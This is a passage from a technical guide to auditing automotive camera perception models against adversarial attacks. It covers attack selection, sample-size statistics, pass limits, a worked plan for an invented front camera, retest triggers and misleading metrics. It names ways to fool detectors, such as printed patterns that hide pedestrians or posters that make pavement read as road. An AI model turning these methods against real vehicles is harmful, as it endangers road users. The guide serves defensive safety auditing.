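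System-level tests are slow, so studies use only three or ten runs, where a model-level test uses hundreds of images. Their results also depend on details that a software update can change. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the violation rate for the same attack on the same detector rose from 0% to 50% when the braking became gentler. A supplier that relies on tracking or braking to compensate for a weak detector should therefore have to repeat the test whenever either changes.

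An auditor needs both kinds of test and has to connect them. The auditor should use the vehicle's braking distances and tracker settings to choose the distances for which to optimise the attack, and can then use the white-box model test to choose which patterns to test by driving the vehicle towards them. If the detector fails at those distances and the car still stops, the auditor should find out which component prevented the accident and whether the attacker could defeat that component too.

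## Choosing the set of attacks and reaching a verdict

An auditor can't run every published attack on every output of a perception system, and most would add nothing to the audit. Which attacks to run depends on the hazard, the attacker and the access the supplier grants. The number of independent test cases limits how firm the verdict can be.

### What published procedures prescribe

PRISSMA, a French project that ran from 2021 to 2024, drew up audit rules for automated shuttles and similar vehicles. Its final report, *Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues), requires suppliers of AI components to characterise the impact of adversarial attacks. It specifies no attack, budget or pass mark, so a supplier could arguably comply with a single FGSM run.

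The French rules are stricter about who runs the tests. The evaluators must be independent of the developers, and the supplier must not see the data used for certification. If a supplier refuses to let its customer audit the development process, an accredited third party must audit it instead. If the supplier refuses that too, the vehicle can't use the component.

Other procedures cover different parts of an audit. Alagarswamy and colleagues provide the three steps of the German sign-classifier audit, but they describe the work of adapting their worst-case requirement to each function as "major". *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) maps the duties in the EU AI Act to checks on data, models, processes and final products. According to usd, BSI's draft A5 framework takes its method from ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard.

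*MetAdv* (2025) describes a test platform, not an audit. The platform connects to the CARLA simulator and offers 23 digital attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and 10 physical ones. A single attack with the right loss function can find more failures than many generic attacks, so running all 33 would not guarantee a thorough audit.

The table separates what these sources prescribe from what remains a recommendation.

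| Part of the audit | Prescribed or advised by a source | Recommendation where sources leave a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test team and data | Independent team, secret test data (Régnier and colleagues) | New images for every retest |
| Choice of attacks | Four fixed attacks, for classifiers only (Croce and Hein) | The selection procedure and coverage table below |
| Pass mark | Justified for each use case (Alagarswamy and colleagues) | One limit per hazard, set before the test |
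| Verdict | Pass or fail (Alagarswamy and colleagues) | A third option, "not established" |

### The selection procedure

No source prescribes the following order. It puts the decisions that rule out the most attacks first.

1. Choose one hazard and state the model error that could cause it, in a form that software can count for each object.
2. Decide where the attacker can act. If they can change only the scene, patches and objects decide the verdict, and attacks on the whole image serve as a baseline. If they could control the camera link, whole-image attacks count towards the verdict too.
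3. Establish what the supplier will share. With the weights, use gradient attacks. Without them, use transfer and query attacks and state the query limit in the verdict.
4. List every step between the camera and the output that could block gradients, including any defence. Plan an approximation or an adaptive attack for each.
5. Choose a loss that measures the error from step 1.
6. Check whether everyone accepts the budget. If they don't, add a smallest-change attack.
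7. Ask whether tracking, sign memory or another sensor could change the outcome. If so, add a system-level test.
8. Calculate how many independent cases the pass limit requires, and what they cost. If the money runs out, cover fewer hazards instead of shortening the attacks.

Step 8 matters because a shortened attack makes the model look better, while anyone who reads the audit report can see that a hazard is missing.

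### Which attacks for which task

We recommend the minimum set in this table for any function that acts on the model's output. We also recommend the additions when a hazard is rated ASIL C or D or when the vehicle has no driver who can intervene.

| Task and attacker's aim | Minimum set, with weights | Minimum set, without weights | Additions for higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: hide a pedestrian | PGD on the highest "pedestrian" confidence; printed pattern with the same loss | Transfer from several detectors; Square Attack; pattern made on those detectors | Smallest-change attack; pattern beside the pedestrian; drives towards a dummy |
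| Detection: invent an object | PGD on confidence in the lane ahead; road poster | Transfer; Square Attack; poster made on other detectors | Drives towards the poster; attack on the box filter, if there is one |
| Detection: mislabel a sign | Targeted PGD on class scores; sticker | Transfer; Square Attack; sticker made on other models | Several wrong classes; complete approaches with sign memory |
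| Segmentation: turn a pedestrian or pavement into road | Auto-PGD towards "road" in that region; roadside poster | Transfer from a network with a similar backbone; Square Attack; poster made on that network | SEA and TsallisPGD on the whole image; drives past the poster |
| Depth: make an object seem further away | PGD on the object's average depth; patch on the object | Transfer; Square Attack; search over roadside objects | Merging attack; road patch; scratched camera cover |

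PGD forms the core of the white-box test because it uses the whole perturbation budget and works with any differentiable loss, including one written for the hazard being tested. The auditor can reuse that loss to optimise a patch. FGSM also belongs in every white-box test as a quick check. Its results can be enough to fail a model, but never enough to pass one.

A smallest-change attack, preferably DDN or FMN, shows how much an input must be altered before the model makes an error. DeepFool is too inaccurate for this, and Carlini and Wagner's original settings require too much computation for a full test set.

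A gradient-free attack is a cross-check on PGD. It rarely finds more failures on an undefended model, so it only needs to run on a sample of the images that survived PGD. If it succeeds on any of them, the auditor should return to the strength checklist before trusting the PGD result.

Patches and other objects in the scene represent the realistic threat, and the auditor has to optimise new ones on the model under test. System-level runs show the consequences of these attacks. *AD²* points out that most earlier work tested one subtask or module in isolation, so it could not capture how a perturbation spreads through the control pipeline.

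### Combining attacks case by case

Suppose a model handles ten images correctly without an attack. PGD makes it fail on images 1 to 6, and Carlini and Wagner's attack makes it fail on images 4 to 8. An attacker could use either one on each image, so the model fails on images 1 to 8 and its robust accuracy is 20%. PGD alone would give 40%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack alone would give 50%.

An attack succeeds only if its change to the image stays within the budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the L2 length of the change, so it can exceed an L∞ limit. If it changed one pixel value in image 8 by 11 levels and the budget allows only 8 levels, image 8 still counts as robust and robust accuracy is 30%.

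Patches need a different rule, because the attacker has to print a pattern before knowing exactly what the camera will see. Suppose three patterns each hide a different 20 of 100 pedestrians. Counting every pedestrian hidden by at least one pattern gives 60, but any single pattern hides only 20. The auditor should choose the strongest pattern on separate images and report its result on the test images. The combined figure is appropriate only if the attacker can choose a pattern for each place.

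The auditor should also score attacks with different budgets separately. A score that combines whole-image and patch attacks applies to an attacker who can do both, which few threat analyses assume.

### How many cases a verdict needs

If a model fails in a share p of all cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%. An auditor who finds no failure in 300 cases can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n cases without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

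Each failure raises the number of cases needed for the same claim:

| Failures found | Cases needed to support a 5% limit | Cases needed to support a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

With 500 cases and a 5% limit, the model can fail in at most 16 cases (3.2%) to pass. With 34 or more failures, the auditor can say with the same confidence that the model exceeds the limit. With 17 to 33 failures, the auditor can't say with that confidence whether the model is within the limit or exceeds it, so a third verdict is useful.

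The bound applies only to the attacks and conditions in the sample. Finding no failures in 300 images taken in dry daylight under PGD gives no bound for dusk, rain or a better attack. The auditor also has to draw cases from the operational design domain without favouring easy ones, and Régnier and colleagues require a justification for how the test runs are distributed.

Frames from one video are not independent. At 17 frames a second, 300 frames last 18 seconds and may show a single pedestrian on a single street. If an auditor takes ten frames from each of 30 drives, and the frames of each drive succeed or fail together, the sample contains only 30 independent cases. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, not the 1% that 300 independent frames would support.

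Régnier and colleagues cite a calculation that a vehicle fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance comes from the same formula, 3 divided by the rate. An adversarial test can't replace those miles, because it measures how often the model fails when attacked, not how often attacks occur.

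### Setting the pass criteria

The new UN rules on automated driving contain little that an audit could copy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

A developer might try to derive the limit from a target for the whole vehicle. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an example, as Régnier and colleagues report. Suppose the developer reserves 1% of that for adversarial attacks, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a vehicle meets an adversarial pattern once in a million hours, and one missed pedestrian in ten dies, the detector may miss

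10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁶ × 0.1) = 1%

of the pedestrians who wear the pattern. The calculation is only as good as the guess about attackers. If patterns turn up ten times as often, the limit falls to 0.1%, and a pattern that works may well become more common.

An auditor does better to set the limit by starting from how much error the vehicle can tolerate, such as the distance error that uses up its stopping margin, and asking whether a competent driver would have avoided the accident. The auditor can then check whether the limit is plausible by deriving one from fatality targets.

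Whatever the limit, the auditor should set it before seeing results, apply it to objects instead of average scores, and use the vehicle's own confidence thresholds. The model should pass only if it meets the criterion for every hazard, since good sign recognition doesn't compensate for missed pedestrians. This rule also keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model that exceeds one of the limits at 5% or less, however many hazards the audit covers.

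The criteria should include a limit on whole-image attacks only if the threat analysis includes someone who could carry them out. Ordinary detectors lose almost all their accuracy when an attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255, so a 5% limit would fail nearly all of them without showing which ones a printed pattern can fool.

### A complete plan for a front camera

This example uses an invented system for city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk. One front camera supplies 17 frames a second to three separate networks, for detection, segmentation and depth. A radar can trigger emergency braking, and the driver supervises. The supplier shares the weights and uses no adversarial defence. The attacker can print things and place them in the scene, but can't access the camera link.

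Hitting a pedestrian at this speed can kill (S3), pedestrians are common in cities (E4), and a supervising driver has little time to react (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which means ASIL D, so the plan includes some of the additions for higher risk. The limits are examples that a real developer would have to justify.

| Hazard | One test case | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Pedestrian 15 to 30 metres ahead with an A3 pattern | No "pedestrian" box above the vehicle's threshold overlaps them | 5% |
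| Pavement read as road | Kerb 10 to 20 metres ahead with a poster beside it | A strip of pavement at least 30 cm wide becomes "road" | 5% |
| Late braking | Car 15 to 30 metres ahead with a patch on its rear | Predicted distance exceeds the measured one by more than 2 metres | 1% |

The auditor collects 500 images from 500 different places, half of them at dusk, and doesn't show them to the supplier. Each contains a pedestrian, a kerb and a car that the models handle correctly without an attack. The auditor optimises the patterns on a separate set of images.

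PGD with 100 steps and 5 restarts on 500 images takes 250,000 gradient computations, or about 3.5 hours at 20 gradients a second. Segmentation can be much slower. Rony and colleagues' run on Cityscapes took 24 hours for the same number of gradients, or about three a second. The plan uses that rate for every segmentation gradient.

| Run | Calculation | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on all three networks | 3 × 500 | 1,500 | 4 minutes |
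| PGD on the detector | 500 × 100 × 5 | 250,000 | 3.5 hours |
| PGD on the depth network | 500 × 100 × 5 | 250,000 | 3.5 hours |
| Auto-PGD on segmentation, shrinking budget | 500 × 300 | 150,000 | 13.9 hours |
| Longer PGD on 50 images, detector and depth | 2 × 50 × 200 × 10 | 200,000 | 2.8 hours |
| FMN on the detector | 500 × 1,000 | 500,000 | 6.9 hours |
| Square Attack on 50 surviving images per network | 3 × 50 × 5,000 | 750,000 | 10.4 hours |
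| Three patterns each for detector and depth | 6 × 5,000 steps × 20 draws | 600,000 | 8.3 hours |
| Three posters for segmentation | 3 × 5,000 steps × 20 draws | 300,000 | 27.8 hours |

The total is about 77 hours on one graphics processor. The audit includes the longer PGD run because Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starts. If the longer run succeeds on more of the 50 images than the standard run did, the auditor has to extend it to all 500. If PGD fails on fewer than 50 images, the auditor runs Square Attack on those images.

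Suppose PGD at 8/255 hides 488 of the 500 pedestrians. This gives the developer a baseline but doesn't count as a failure, because no attacker in the threat analysis can change those pixels. The auditor then inserts the strongest pattern for each hazard into the 500 images. For the track tests, they print each pattern and run 60 approaches per hazard, varying the factors in the physical test grid and taking one frame from each approach.

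| Hazard | Limit | Failures in 500 images | Failures in 60 approaches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 5% | 41 | 9 | Fail |
| Pavement read as road | 5% | 9 | 0 | Pass |
| Late braking | 1% | 3 | 0 | Not established |

For late braking, three failures in 500 images is a rate of 0.6%, but supporting a 1% limit takes 773 images with no more than three failures. The auditor could add 273 images if the plan set out that option in advance. Adding images until the result looks good would raise the chance of a wrong pass. The track runs don't support a 1% limit either, because 60 approaches without a failure are only enough for a limit of 5%.

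Suppose the radar stopped the car in all nine approaches in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The detector still fails its own requirement, but the manufacturer might argue that the vehicle is safe anyway. Nine successes are weak evidence for that, since the radar could still fail in up to 28% of such cases. The manufacturer would need many more runs in which the detector misses the pedestrian, and the approval would then depend on the radar.

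### What the audit report must contain

Another laboratory should be able to check the verdict without asking the auditor anything. A complete audit report gives:

- the version of the weights and software, the thresholds and the camera
- each hazard, attacker, budget and limit, with the date on which the auditor fixed them
- where the test cases came from, and how many the auditor excluded because the model already failed
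- the settings, library versions and random seeds of every run, including abandoned ones
- the result of each attack on each case, with the controls
- the results of the strength checks
- any access that the supplier refused
- the verdict for each hazard, with its confidence bound and conditions

Régnier and colleagues require that an independent party who repeats an evaluation with the same data and metrics gets the same result. For cybersecurity, they accept a justification instead, because they consider reproducibility "almost never possible". Audits that use digital attacks can meet a stricter standard, because a second laboratory can run the model on the stored attacked images and confirm each failure in seconds, even if it can't repeat the search exactly. The auditor should therefore keep the images and prints, but in a confidential annex, because they are working attacks.

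Manufacturers may soon have to disclose more of this information. *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), from UNECE's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA), would require them to tell the testing service which hardware and software influence performance, and to supply test reports.

### When a change requires a new test

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. It must also record which systems the update may affect and whether the update passed verification and validation. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, names ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard.

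UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommend that updates not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. New weights can change a network's response to attacks even if its accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same, so an auditor should treat them as a significant modification. The triggers in this table are recommendations.

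| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, even with the same design | All attacks, with newly optimised patterns |
| Confidence threshold, box filter, resizing or compression | Digital attacks and patches on the affected outputs |
| Camera, lens or image processing | Patches, with new prints and track tests |
| Tracking, planning, braking or another sensor | System-level tests |
| Wider operational design domain | All tests in the added conditions |
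| A new attack that fits the threat model | That attack, on the current version |
| Software that perception and driving don't use | Nothing, but record the reason |

The stored attacked images are a useful first check on new weights. If the new model still fails on them, further testing may be unnecessary. If it handles them all, the auditor has learned little, because the developer may have trained on similar images, and attacks computed on old weights often don't transfer to new ones.

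New attacks are a reason to retest even if the vehicle hasn't changed. Régnier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a new attack bypasses each defence within a few months.

A retest also needs new images. A model exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. A supplier who submits five slightly different versions of such a model has up to a 23% chance that at least one passes. If the images stay the same, the supplier can also tune the model to them, so the French rules suggest changing the test data regularly.

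### How an audit can mislead

The same result can look very different depending on the metric reported. Suppose a test set contains 500 pedestrians, the detector finds 400 of them without an attack, and the attack hides 100 of those 400. The attack success rate is 25% if only the detected pedestrians count and 20% if all of them do. Robust accuracy, the share of all pedestrians still detected under attack, is 60%. A supplier could truthfully write that the attack "affects only one pedestrian in five", although the detector misses two in five under attack.

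Averaging across attacks can also conceal a failure. If five attacks hide 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 60% of pedestrians, the average is 14%, but an attacker would use the one that hides 60%. Adding more weak attacks lowers the average further.

A supplier may also submit a model that differs from the one in the car. Engineers often compress a network before installing it, by rounding its weights to fewer bits, and the auditor may receive the uncompressed version. Comparing the outputs of both versions on a few hundred ordinary and attacked images can reveal the difference, but the final runs should use the software that ships in the vehicle.

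The wording of the verdict can also introduce error. "Robust to adversarial attacks" is a far broader claim than any test can support. For the invented camera, a pass on the pavement test would read: "With 95% confidence, the strongest of three posters optimised with full access to the segmentation network makes it label a strip of pavement as road in fewer than 5% of cases, by day and at dusk, at 10 to 20 metres." A reader can tell from this wording that the test did not cover rain, other posters or a camera with a scratched cover.
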